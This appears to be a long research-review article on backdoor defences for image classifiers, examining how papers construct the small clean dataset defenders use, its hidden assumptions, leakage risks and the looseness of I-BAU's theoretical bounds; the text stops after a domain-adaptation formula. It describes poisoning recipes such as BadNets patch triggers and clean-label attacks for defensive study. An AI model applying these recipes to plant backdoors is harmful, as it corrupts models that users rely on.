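# The small clean dataset in backdoor defence research: how it is built, what it assumes and whether it is realistic

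## Backdoor attacks, their defences and the defender's clean data

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model's training so that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Most methods for removing a backdoor from a trained model use a small collection of ordinary, correctly labelled examples that the attacker has not touched, called the defender set. Papers also call it the base set, auxiliary data, reserved data or holdout data, and nearly all describe it as "clean", a word that covers several different requirements.

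*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes backdoor attacks on users who pay someone else to train a network or who download a trained one. They normally check the network's accuracy on held-back images before accepting it, but this check misses the backdoor because none of those images contains the trigger. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues backdoored a handwritten-digit classifier, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The classifier's error rate on normal digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, but it gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of digits with the pixel.

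### A worked example on CIFAR-10

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and ship. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

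In a BadNets-style attack on CIFAR-10, close to the one in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023), the attacker picks a target class, such as airplane, and a trigger, such as a 3×3 patch at a fixed spot. The attacker takes 5,000 of the 50,000 training images at random, pastes the patch onto each and changes the label to "airplane". Nothing else about the training needs to change. The network learns to distinguish classes such as frogs and ships using the 45,000 untouched images. It also learns to associate the patch with airplane, because every training image with the patch has that label.

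Experimenters check whether the attack worked by running the test images through the network twice, once unchanged and once with the patch added. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) did this with a ResNet-18, a common image network. It classified 93.73% of the unchanged images correctly and assigned 99.97% of the patched ones to the target class. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that reimplements 20 attacks and 32 defences, reports 93.65% accuracy for a closely related network trained without poisoned data, so accuracy on the unchanged images alone gives the user no reason to suspect an attack.

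Among the many variants, "clean-label" attacks skip the relabelling. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so a person who compares labels with pictures finds no mistake. "All-to-all" attacks relabel each triggered image as the next class instead of using a single target class.

### Scoring an attack and a repair

The two runs in the example give the two standard measures. Write $f$ for the model, $E$ for the evaluation set (images $x$ with true labels $y$), $t$ for the target class and $A(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added. Then

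$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in E : f(x)=y\}|}{|E|}$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in E : y\neq t,\ f(A(x))=t\}|}{|\{(x,y)\in E : y\neq t\}|}$$

ASR stands for attack success rate. A good repair brings it down and leaves clean accuracy where it was.

The condition $y \neq t$ excludes real airplanes from the ASR. Classifying a patched airplane as "airplane" is not evidence of a backdoor, because a model without one would do the same. If all ten CIFAR-10 classes were included, a flawless model would have an ASR of 10%. Wu and Wang therefore remove the target-class images, so that an ideal defence scores close to zero, though not exactly zero, because even a model without a backdoor sometimes mistakes a ship for an airplane. Conventions differ enough to affect comparisons between papers. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues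 (2021) treat an ASR near 10% on CIFAR-10 as satisfactory, since random guessing would produce the target label that often.

ASR can also fall without the model being properly repaired. If the model used to classify the patched frog as an airplane and now classifies it as a truck, ASR has fallen but the model is still wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore add robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their true label. ASR and robust accuracy can sum to at most 1, and any remainder is the share of triggered images classified as neither the target class nor their true class.

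Only the experimenter can compute the attack success rate (ASR), because this requires the trigger. A real defender can measure clean accuracy but has to infer how well the backdoor works.

### When the defender steps in, and with what data

Wu and colleagues sort defences by when the defender acts. Before training, the defender has a suspect dataset and tries to pick out the poisoned samples. During training, the defender has the same dataset and can also change the learning procedure to stop the model from learning the backdoor. After training, the defender has the finished model but not the training data. At inference time, the defender examines each incoming input and often keeps a few trusted samples for comparison. Abad and colleagues classify nearly 60% of the defences they surveyed as post-training and 33% as in-training.

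*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) describes an early defence that filters the training dataset itself. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, finds the images in each class whose internal activations are outliers, deletes those images and trains again. On CIFAR-10, the retrained networks did about as well as a network trained without poisoned data, on both plain and triggered test images.

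In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) assume this kind of defender. The defender has full access to the training set and full control of the training, but has no separate clean data and no guarantee that any single image is free of the trigger. They say the difficulty is that such a defender has no reliable baseline for how clean samples behave.

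*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020), a companion paper by the same three authors, describes the post-training defender. This could be the user of a phone app, who has the classifier inside the app but will never see its training data. The paper assumes that this defender has an independent set of clean labelled images. The post-training defender therefore has perhaps 500 images, all known to be clean, instead of the training-stage defender's 50,000, any of which could be poisoned.

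The division has exceptions. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) presents a training-stage defence that also needs 100 trusted "seed" images on CIFAR-10, and *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) lists two more training-stage methods that take 1% and 10% of the training data as seeds. Some post-training methods need no data, such as CLP, which prunes a network by inspecting only its weights. But defences usually do need trusted data. BackdoorBench lists a benign subset among the inputs of more than 20 of its 32 defences.

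### What the clean data does

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training for a short while on the defender set, adjusting the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on those clean images. Defenders hope the backdoor will fade because nothing in the new data reinforces it. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) explains that the backdoor may survive because neurons that respond to the trigger tend to be inactive on clean images. Gradient descent only updates neurons that fire on at least one input, so the backdoor neurons keep their weights. In the paper's tests, fine-tuning removed a backdoor from a face recogniser but only cut the ASR of one in a speech recogniser from 77% to 43.5%. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how well the model already fits the defender set. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed a network's activations far more when the attacker had poisoned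 10% of the training data than when the attacker had poisoned 5%. Their likely explanation is that the 5% model had little left to correct, since it already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 92% for the 10% model.

Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images. In the version by Liu and colleagues, the defender records each neuron's average activation on these images and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on the images drops past a threshold. With a limit of 4 percentage points, this cut the speech backdoor's success rate from 77% to 13%. Liu and colleagues also built an attack that anticipates pruning by training the network to use the same neurons for the clean task and the backdoor. Pruning and then fine-tuning reduced the original speech backdoor's success rate to 2% and the pruning-aware one's to zero. Wu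 and Wang's method, ANP, searches for the small changes to neurons that most damage accuracy on the defender set, then prunes the neurons most sensitive to such changes. They expect a tiny set to be enough because a ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, compared with about 11 million weights, so there is much less to estimate. With 500 clean images, ANP reduced the success rate of the worked example's CIFAR-10 backdoor from 99.97% to 0.45% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. Fine-tuning on the same 500 images left the success rate at 11.70%. Doubling the learning rate reduced it to 2.95% but lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points.

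Trigger reconstruction uses clean images as canvases. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, take each class in turn, suppose that it is the attacker's target, and look for the smallest patch that sends clean images of other classes there:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t,\ f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m| \quad\text{for } x\in X$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean images, $\Delta$ is a pattern of pixels, and $m$ is a mask with values from 0 to 1 that sets how far the pattern overwrites each pixel. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model predicts $y_t$, the class under suspicion, and the term $\lambda|m|$ penalises large patches. The true target class needs a much smaller patch than the other classes because the attacker has already trained the model to take a shortcut to it, so an outlier test on the patch sizes identifies that class. The defender can then paste the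 recovered patch onto clean images, keep their correct labels, and train the model on them. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes this last step as unlearning the trigger. This step uses the defender set a second time and relies on its labels.

Adversarial unlearning merges the search and the repair into one problem. The method of Zeng and colleagues, I-BAU, looks for model weights $\theta$ that solve

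$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

where $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ is the defender set, $L$ is the classification loss and $C$ caps the size of the perturbation $\delta$. The inner step finds the one perturbation that, added to every clean image, does the most harm. It aims away from the correct label instead of towards the target, since the defender does not know the target. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answers anyway. Simply alternating the two steps gave erratic results over 20 runs, so I-BAU's weight update also estimates how the worst perturbation will shift as the weights change. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 of the 50,000 training images poisoned, the method took a BadNets model from an ASR of 98.28% to 12.30%, while clean accuracy went from 84.94% to 83.35%. Everything the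 method learns about possible triggers, it learns from how the model treats those $n$ images.

### Five properties under one word

A paper that assumes its defender has "clean data" is usually making five assumptions, and a real dataset could meet some of them but not others.

The defender's data is "clean" in the literal sense that its images contain no triggers. In fine-tuning, for example, a patched frog labelled "airplane" in the defender set would reinforce the backdoor.

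The clean dataset is also assumed to have correct labels, which is a separate condition from having no triggers. A clean-label poison has a correct label but contains a trigger, while an annotator's mistake produces a wrong label without a trigger. Methods differ in how much they need labels. Fine-tuning and I-BAU train on them directly. For their detection method, Xiang and colleagues note that a defender with unlabelled images could use the suspect model's predictions as labels, as long as the model's error rate is low.

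Zeng and colleagues assume in their problem statement that the defender's clean images come from the same distribution as the model's training data before the attacker poisons it. Xiang and colleagues require a looser match. They give the example of a dog-breed classifier trained on one database and checked with another, which also contains dog images but may differ in the cameras, the framing or the mix of dogs.

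Another assumption is that the clean dataset contains images of every class. Xiang and colleagues state this requirement explicitly, because their method searches for a perturbation between each pair of classes and needs images of the source class. Pruning also depends on it, though less obviously. If the defender's dataset has no ships, neurons that only recognise ships will look as dormant as backdoor neurons. The accuracy check that should stop the pruning will not detect their loss, because it contains no ships either.

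Researchers usually assume that the model has not trained on the defender's clean images. Abad and colleagues describe this as part of a standard assumption in the literature. Using unseen images keeps the set out of the attacker's reach and avoids the problem of fine-tuning on images the model already fits. Not all studies follow this assumption. For example, Wang and colleagues ran their trigger search on training images and reported that test images worked about as well.

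### Why the set is small

The usual reason for assuming a small clean set is that a defender with plenty of clean data could discard the suspect model and train a new one instead of repairing it. Zeng and colleagues define the problem so that the clean set must be much smaller than the amount needed to train an accurate model from scratch.

The early work assumed a shortage of computing power rather than data. In the scenario of Liu and colleagues, the user owns the whole training set and sends it to the untrusted trainer, so the defender set could be as large as the user likes. Fine-tuning AlexNet, an older image network, took them under an hour, against more than six days for training it from scratch, and they remark that repair is only attractive if it takes much less computation than retraining. Data becomes scarce when the user downloads a model or, in a case that Wang and colleagues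 raise, holds the infected model and some validation data but not the original training set. Retraining is then impossible, however much computing power the user has.

Clean-data budgets such as Wu and Wang's 500 images, 1% of CIFAR-10's training set, fit this second account. But the retraining argument only sets an upper limit on the budget, so it is equally consistent with 5,000 images, 50 or none. It also has no bearing on whether the images a defender can find will have the other properties.

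## How papers and benchmarks build the defender's dataset

Experimenters can easily give a simulated defender all five properties. They start from a public dataset that already has labels and contains every class, and they know which images carry the trigger because they put it there. They only have to choose which of the other images the defender gets, and this choice varies considerably between papers that use the phrase "a small clean dataset".

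### I-BAU's split of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

To test I-BAU, the adversarial unlearning method, Zeng and colleagues poison 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and train a network on all 50,000 for 50 passes through the data. They then give the defender a sample of 5,000 of the 10,000 test images and keep the rest for scoring.

The published numbers fit this account. The main CIFAR-10 comparison reports accuracy and ASR for undefended models under eight attacks, and all sixteen scores are multiples of 0.02 percentage points, the equivalent of one image in 5,000. The ASR scores fit this pattern too, which suggests that Zeng and colleagues left the target class in when they computed ASR, since removing it would have left only about 4,500 images. Keeping it in would also explain why they accept an ASR near 10% as a success.

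The second dataset is GTSRB, which has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images of German road signs in 43 classes. According to an appendix, the defender again gets 5,000 test images, and the remaining 7,630 are for scoring. The defender's set is therefore 10% the size of the training set on CIFAR-10 and about 13% on GTSRB.

Zeng and colleagues gave I-BAU and its competitors the same 5,000 images, except for one method that trains a new model on the poisoned data and needs no clean set. At least one of the others, DeepInspect, was designed to work without clean samples by generating substitute images from the model itself. They supplied it with the 5,000 real images "for a fair comparison", so their results show how DeepInspect performs with a defender set it was not designed to need.

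### Four sources for the defender's images

Splitting the test set, as I-BAU does, gives the defender images that the model has never seen and the attacker has never touched. It also leaves the whole training set for building the backdoored model, so an experimenter can use the split with any model trained on the standard training set, including a downloaded one. However, fewer test images remain for evaluation.

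Wu and Wang avoid that drawback by holding images back from training. In their tests of ANP, the pruning method, they train each backdoored network on 45,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and take the defender's images from the other 5,000. The defender gets 500 of these in the main experiments, and 50 or all 5,000 in additional ones. The test set stays whole, but the experimenter has to train every backdoored model specially, with a tenth less data. Wu and Wang assume that the defender has downloaded a model and knows nothing about its training data. The held-back images fit this assumption in that the model never trained on them, but they come from the same collection as its training images.

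A third option is to give the defender clean images from the model's own training data. BackdoorBench seems to do this. Wu and colleagues say that its fine-tuning-based defences use 5% of the training data (2,500 images on CIFAR-10). They do not say outright that the backdoored model had trained on those images, but one of their measurements makes it very likely. Under a clean-label attack that poisoned 5% of the training set, the model classified 99% of the defender's images correctly before any defence. The same type of network, trained without poison, gets 93.65% on test images. Chance cannot explain a gap that large in a sample of 2,500, and the obvious explanation is that the model had trained on the defender's images.

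Besides giving the defender data, this third construction assumes they know which training images are clean. A random draw of 2,500 images from a training set with 5% poison would include about 125 poisoned ones. The experimenter avoids this by drawing from the original clean dataset. A real defender could do the same only if they had supplied the training data, like the user in the outsourcing scenario of Liu and colleagues, and had kept a copy.

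*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) may belong in the same group. Its method, NAD, first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on the defender set, and this copy becomes the teacher. NAD then trains the original model on the same images, with an extra penalty when its internal attention maps (summaries of where in the image its neurons respond) differ from the teacher's. The defender has "a small subset of clean training data", 5% in the main experiments. It is unclear from the main text whether the backdoored model had trained on that subset or whether Li and colleagues had set it aside, as Wu and Wang did.

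The last construction causes test-set leakage because it uses the same test images for the defence and for the scoring. A network can memorise a few thousand images, so its clean accuracy after fine-tuning on them would partly measure memorisation. ASR could also come out too low, because each patched image in the evaluation would differ only by its patch from an image the defender had trained on.

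None of the papers discussed so far reports doing this, but Liu and colleagues' account of Fine-Pruning does not rule it out. Their defender prunes with a held-out validation set that the attacker cannot access, yet their three datasets are split only into training and test parts: 3,000 and 1,684 recordings for speech, 6,889 and 1,724 images for traffic signs, and a 90/10 split of 128,300 face images. Liu and colleagues do not say which part the validation set comes from, or whether they also scored the repaired network on it.

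### Why familiar images may give a weaker signal

The difference between seen and unseen images matters most for methods based on fine-tuning, because fine-tuning learns from the model's errors. For the usual classification loss, the effect of one image on the model's raw score $z_k$ for class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $k$, and the last term is 1 for the true class $y$ and 0 for the others. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.5, the image pushes that class's score up with a strength of 0.5. If the model is already 99% sure, the push is 0.01, fifty times weaker.

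In the BackdoorBench example, a model that classifies 99% of 2,500 images correctly gets 25 wrong. At 93.65%, the accuracy typical of unseen images, it would get about 159 wrong. Correctly classified images also contribute to the gradient, but they contribute less if the model has trained on them, because it tends to classify those images with higher confidence. Fine-tuning on them is therefore likely to change the weights very little, including the weights that carry the backdoor.

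Wu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training data from 0.1% to 10%. After fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse, the ASR first rose with the amount of poison and then fell sharply. All four methods fine-tune on the same 5% of the training data. In the January 2024 version of the paper, Wu and colleagues said the model's close fit to these images was the reason backdoors survived best at middling poison rates, but in the July 2024 version they called it one possible reason.

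The more cautious wording is right because their main example has a complication. The model got 99% of the defender's images right at 5% poisoning but only 92% at 10%. A clean-label attack only poisons images of the target class, which makes up exactly 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. At the higher rate, the attack would therefore have poisoned the whole class, and the model would have had no training images of that class without the trigger. If it got 99% of the other nine classes right and failed on every clean image of the target class, it would score 89%, so it only needs to get about three in ten of those clean images right to reach 92%.

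On this reading, the model at 10% poisoning fit clean images worse mainly in one class, which it could hardly recognise without the trigger. The defender set contained about 250 clean examples of that class, and fine-tuning on them would change the model a great deal where the backdoor is. Unfamiliar images still have more effect than familiar ones here, but the case is too unusual to show how much a defender usually loses by having only familiar ones.

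Methods that perturb the model or its inputs should be less affected by memorisation. ANP measures the loss after perturbing neurons, and I-BAU measures it after perturbing images, so the loss can be large even on images the model has memorised. Wu and colleagues found that these two methods did relatively well at all five poison rates, except against a few attacks. Neural Cleanse's trigger search also perturbs its inputs, which may be why it worked about equally well on training and test images. These results fit the explanation, but the methods differ in many other ways.

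### What is documented for each defence

The table lists what the papers state about the defender's images. "Separate" means that no image is used for both the defence and scoring.

| Defence | Tested by | Source of the defender's images | Size | Had the model trained on them? | Separate from the scored images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | Zeng and colleagues | Test set | 5,000 | No | Yes |
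| Neural Cleanse | Zeng and colleagues | Test set | 5,000 | No | Yes |
| Fine-Pruning | Liu and colleagues | Held-out validation set for pruning; source of fine-tuning images not stated | Not stated | No for the validation set; otherwise not stated | Not stated |
| Fine-Pruning | Zeng and colleagues | Test set | 5,000 | No | Yes |
| NAD | Li and colleagues | Training data | 5% (2,500 on CIFAR-10) | Not stated in the main text | Implied by the use of training data |
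| ANP | Wu and Wang | Training images held back from the attacker's model | 500; also 50 and 5,000 | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse in BackdoorBench | Wu and colleagues | Training data | 5% (2,500 on CIFAR-10) | Not stated, but very likely | Implied by the use of training data |

The data used to run a defence can change from one paper to the next even when the results are reported under the same name, as happened with Neural Cleanse. Wang and colleagues ran their trigger search on training images. Zeng and colleagues kept the original settings but used their 5,000 test images instead. BackdoorBench uses training images, but only 5% of them.

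Anyone re-running Fine-Pruning has more to decide, because Liu and colleagues did not specify the amount of data. Zeng and colleagues say in one appendix section that they used 1,000 of the 5,000 images to decide when to stop pruning and 4,000 to fine-tune. In another, they say they used half for pruning and the rest for fine-tuning. They also set the stopping threshold at 20%, while Liu and colleagues used 4 percentage points.

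Results for Fine-Pruning vary widely between papers. Against a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 99.73% in the tests by Li and colleagues and 96.66% in those by Zeng and colleagues, but only 5.34% in those by Wu and Wang, who gave it the fewest images, so more data can't explain the lower ASR. The three papers used different networks. Li and colleagues suspect that theirs had so few neurons in its last convolutional layer, the only layer that Fine-Pruning prunes, that the same neurons served both the normal task and the backdoor. Because the network, attack settings, stopping rule and data all differ between the papers, the effect of the data can't be worked out by comparing published tables.

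The sizes in the table may also understate what a defender needs. Many methods use clean images both to repair the model and to decide when to stop or how strongly to intervene. Li and colleagues advise stopping NAD when accuracy on validation images no longer improves, and increasing the weight of its attention penalty until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. They do not say in the main text whether the validation images come out of the 5%. If the images are separate, the defender needs more than 5%; otherwise, fewer images are left for the repair. When Zeng and colleagues re-ran Fine-Pruning, they counted both uses within one total.

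Experimenters also rarely use the images unaltered. Li and colleagues shift each image slightly and fill the gap with black, mirror some images left to right, and blank out a small square. These are standard ways to get more out of a small dataset, but they can affect the properties that make it "clean". Plain fine-tuning did better in their tests than they expected, and they suggest that the black edges may have resembled the black-and-white BadNets trigger. If so, the defender was accidentally training on something like triggered images with correct labels, which trigger reconstruction tries to achieve on purpose.

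The same processing did harm on road signs. When Zeng and colleagues ran NAD on GTSRB with NAD's published preprocessing, accuracy under the BadNets attack fell from 97.69% to 15.19%. They point out that mirroring changes the meaning of a road sign. A mirrored "keep left" sign looks like "keep right" but still has its old label, so the defence mislabelled some of the defender's correctly labelled images.

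### What halving the test set costs

When the defender takes half of the test images, the scores become less precise. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the experimenter scores it on $n$ randomly chosen images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Halving the CIFAR-10 test set from 10,000 images to 5,000 raises the standard error from 0.36 to 0.50 percentage points at 85% accuracy, which is close to the accuracy of Zeng and colleagues' undefended models. The 95% margin grows from about ±0.7 points to ±1.0. For an ASR of 10%, the standard error rises from 0.30 to 0.42 points. GTSRB loses less precision because 7,630 of its 12,630 test images remain. At 99% accuracy, its standard error rises from 0.09 to 0.11 points.

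This is a small drawback. Backdoor papers mostly report ASR falling from nearly 100% to below 20%, and no plausible sampling error could explain a drop that large. Sampling error matters more for small differences in clean accuracy. Zeng and colleagues treat two defences as comparable if their accuracies differ by no more than 1 point, which is a sensible margin for 5,000 images.

Comparisons between models scored on the same images are more precise than these figures suggest, because an image that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. For example, I-BAU's repair of the BadNets model lowered accuracy by 1.59 points. If exactly one of the two models was right on 6% of the images, the standard error of the drop would be about $\sqrt{0.06/5000}$, or 0.35 points, which is less than a quarter of the drop.

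Sampling error in the test images is only part of the uncertainty. A different set of 5,000 images for the defender could have led to a different repair, and another training run could have produced a different backdoor. Scoring on more test images does not reduce either kind of variation, but repeating the experiment reveals it. Wu and Wang averaged their main results over five runs with different random seeds.

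### Separate images from an identical distribution

Splitting the test set prevents direct leakage, since the model is never scored on an image the defender used. It also guarantees that the defender's images and the scored images are alike in every other respect.

Let $T$ be a test set of $N$ images, from which the experimenter picks $n$ at random for the defender set $D$ and keeps the other $m$ as the evaluation set $E$. Then for any property $g$ of an image,

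$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in D} g(x)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in E} g(x)\right]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\in T} g(x)$$

When a test set is split in half at random, both halves match the full set on average in any property, such as brightness, camera type, the share of ships, the rate of labelling errors or the model's own loss. The halves differ only by chance, and with thousands of images these differences are tiny. For example, a random half of the CIFAR-10 test set contains 500 images from each class, give or take about 15.

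A defender who collected images independently would not get such a close match. The photographs might come from other cameras, show the objects from other angles, or include many ships and few frogs. An experiment with a random split cannot measure how much these differences matter because it eliminates them. Holding images back from the training set has the same effect if the dataset's training and test images come from one collection.

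The GTSRB results show how much a defender can gain from access to the evaluation pool. Repairing a model normally lowers its clean accuracy, as every defence that Zeng and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 did. On GTSRB, however, the clean accuracy of the BadNets-poisoned model rose from 97.69% to 99.38% with I-BAU and to 99.34% with Fine-Pruning. I-BAU thus removed nearly three-quarters of the model's errors on ordinary road signs, a gain separate from removing the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues attribute the increase to the 5,000 clean images. Both repaired models were also more accurate than a network trained on GTSRB without poison, for which Wu and colleagues report 98.11%, although that was a different network.

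Near-duplicates could be part of the reason. A random split puts each file on only one side, but it can put two photographs of the same physical sign, taken moments apart, on opposite sides. If a test set contains many such pairs, the defender will train on close copies of the images used for scoring. Splitting by object or by recording would prevent this, where the dataset identifies the object or recording each image comes from.

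### How common the assumption is

Abad and colleagues provide the broadest count of what defence papers assume. Their 183 papers come from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus two widely used defences published elsewhere, one of which is Fine-Pruning. Nearly 60% of the defences, or about 110, act after training. About 60 more act during training, and fewer than 5% act before training or combine stages. Most of the papers therefore assume a defender who receives a finished model, the situation where a separate clean dataset matters most.

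Abad and colleagues assume that the defender has a clean holdout set that the model has not trained on. They call this the standard assumption and apply it to every threat model they discuss, from full access to the training process to queries alone. The defender uses the set to measure clean accuracy and as a reference for spotting anomalies. They do not say whether the defender should use separate images for each purpose, and the description of Fine-Pruning omits the same detail.

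They also chart which resources defences need at each stage. Defences commonly need extra models, which the defender often has to train from scratch. Poisoned data is the second most common resource among pre-training defences, so the defender would need examples of the attack in advance. Many methods need clean training data.

Abad and colleagues consider this last requirement unrealistic when models are shared among many users, as on Hugging Face. They recommend instead using data with the same feature distribution as the training set, but without the exact training images.

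That recommendation would rule out the construction BackdoorBench appears to use but allow those of Zeng and colleagues and of Wu and Wang. However, it addresses only one of the five properties, whether the model has trained on the images. It still assumes that the defender's data matches the training distribution. A random split satisfies this assumption automatically, but someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger may have no way to check it.

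Other counts in the survey show how hard it is to assess the effect of these choices from the literature. Only about 20% of papers use ImageNet-1K, a set of more than a million images in 1,000 classes. Fine-Pruning, the third most popular baseline, does not specify its data source, so many later authors have had to choose one themselves. About 80% of papers publish their code, which may be the only place where the split is recorded. Only about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences report clean accuracy, the measure that improved on GTSRB. Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

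## What theory says about small clean datasets

I-BAU's theoretical guarantee depends on the defender's images coming from the same distribution as the images used to score the defence, and a random split meets this condition. Zeng and colleagues study how well a model that resists triggers on the defender's $n$ images will resist them on new images. They give two upper bounds on the error rate, one for linear classifiers and one for neural networks.

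### I-BAU's bound for linear models

For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\xi$ over the draw of the defender set:

$$\Pr\big[\text{the model misclassifies } x+\delta\big]\ \le\ \hat R_\gamma(\theta)+\frac{2B(\chi+C)}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}}$$

The left side is the chance that the repaired model misclassifies a new image $x$ when it carries the trigger $\delta$. Classifying the image as the attacker's target is one such error, so a low value would also mean a low ASR.

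$\hat R_\gamma(\theta)$ is the share of the defender's own images that the model gets wrong with the trigger added, or gets right by less than a margin $\gamma$. The defender can't compute this share directly because they don't know the trigger. If I-BAU's search finds the most harmful perturbation within the size cap $C$ and the model withstands it, the share is small for every trigger within the cap. The guarantee therefore depends on the search succeeding and on the trigger being an added pattern no larger than $C$. Zeng and colleagues set $C$ to 10 in their experiments, where one of the triggers has a size of 8.74.

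The middle term accounts for the model's flexibility, since a flexible model can fit $n$ images by luck. $B$ caps the size of the weights, and $\chi$ caps the size of the images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, so $\chi$ can be as high as $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. With $C=10$, the term is about $13B$ for 100 images and $1.9B$ for 5,000.

The middle term seems to lack a factor of $1/\gamma$. If the defender divides all the weights and the margin by 1,000, every prediction stays the same and so does $\hat R_\gamma$, but the middle term becomes 1,000 times smaller. Rescaling alone can't tighten a valid bound. The factor is probably missing because the proof measures the flexibility of the model's raw output, while the lemma it uses is about a loss whose slope is $1/\gamma$.

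The last term allows for an unlucky draw of images. At $\xi=0.05$ it is about 0.37 for $n=100$, 0.16 for $n=500$ and 0.05 for $n=5{,}000$. With 100 images, the bound can't guarantee an error rate below 37%, even if the model makes no errors on the defender set and before the middle term is added. Reducing the last term to 0.01 would take about 135,000 images, more than twice the whole of CIFAR-10.

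The theorem can guarantee nothing better than these figures, but the real error may be much lower. Zeng and colleagues compared a repaired network's error on the defender's images with its error on test images. The gap was 1.67 percentage points with 500 images and 0.35 with 5,000.

### The bound for neural networks

The version for neural networks replaces the middle term with $8/n$ plus

$$\frac{48\ln(n)\,\big(\|X\|+\sqrt n\big)\sqrt{\ln(2W(W+n))}}{\gamma n}\ \Big(\prod_i s_i\varrho_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i (a_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

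Here $X$ is the table of the defender's images, $W$ is the width of the widest layer, $s_i$ and $a_i$ are two measures of the size of layer $i$'s weights, and $\varrho_i$ is the steepness of its activation function. Because a backdoor trigger is the same for every image, Zeng and colleagues can treat it in the proof as extra weights in the first layer. That layer's size becomes $a_1=a_0(1+m\sqrt n\,C)$, where $a_0$ is its size without the trigger and $m$ is the layer's number of outputs.

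Zeng and colleagues say that the bound improves as $n$ grows, but the formula doesn't support this. The $\sqrt n$ in $a_1$ cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ from the first fraction, and the remaining logarithms grow with $n$.

The bound is also far too loose to be informative at these sizes. With $n=5{,}000$, $W=512$ and $C=10$, and the most favourable assumptions elsewhere (ignoring $\|X\|$ and giving the first layer a single output), the first fraction is about $23/\gamma$ and the final bracket is at least $1+\sqrt n\,C$, or about 708. A large margin doesn't help, because a network can only classify an image by a margin $\gamma$ if $\prod s_i\varrho_i$ is at least about $\gamma/93$, and if no image clears the margin, $\hat R_\gamma$ is already 1. Multiplying these values gives an upper limit of more than 170 on a probability. For $n=100$ the same calculation gives about 88.

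Zeng and colleagues also checked the theorem against network width. The bound rises with $W$, but the measured gap fell from 0.35 points for a ResNet-18 of width 512 to 0.24 for a DenseNet-121 of width 1,024. They read this as agreement with the theorem, although the trend is the opposite of the bound's. The result is also only weak evidence against the theorem, because the networks differ in much besides width.

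The case for small defender sets is therefore empirical. A bound on triggered errors also can't show whether a shortage of data harms backdoor removal or clean accuracy. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), a 1% defender set on GTSRB still reduced the ASR to zero but cut clean accuracy from 94.23% to 70.17%. *TARE* (2026) likewise found that the amount of clean data mostly affected the reported accuracy loss from fine-pruning and hardly affected the part due to removing the backdoor.

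### When the defender's images come from elsewhere

Both bounds compare an average over the defender's images with an expected value over future images. The standard proof introduces a second set of $n$ new images and swaps them at random with the defender's. Swapping makes no difference on average only if both sets come from the same distribution. If the defender's images come from another source, the bounds still hold, but only for new images from that source. The images must also be independent, so 5,000 photographs of the same few hundred road signs support a weaker bound than 5,000 photographs of different signs.

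Domain adaptation is the study of models that learn from one distribution and then face another. Ben-David and colleagues proved its best-known bound in 2010. In the notation of *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), it is

$$\epsilon_{\mathcal T}(h)\ \le\ \epsilon_{\mathcal S}(h)+\tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(\mathcal S,\mathcal T)+\beta$$

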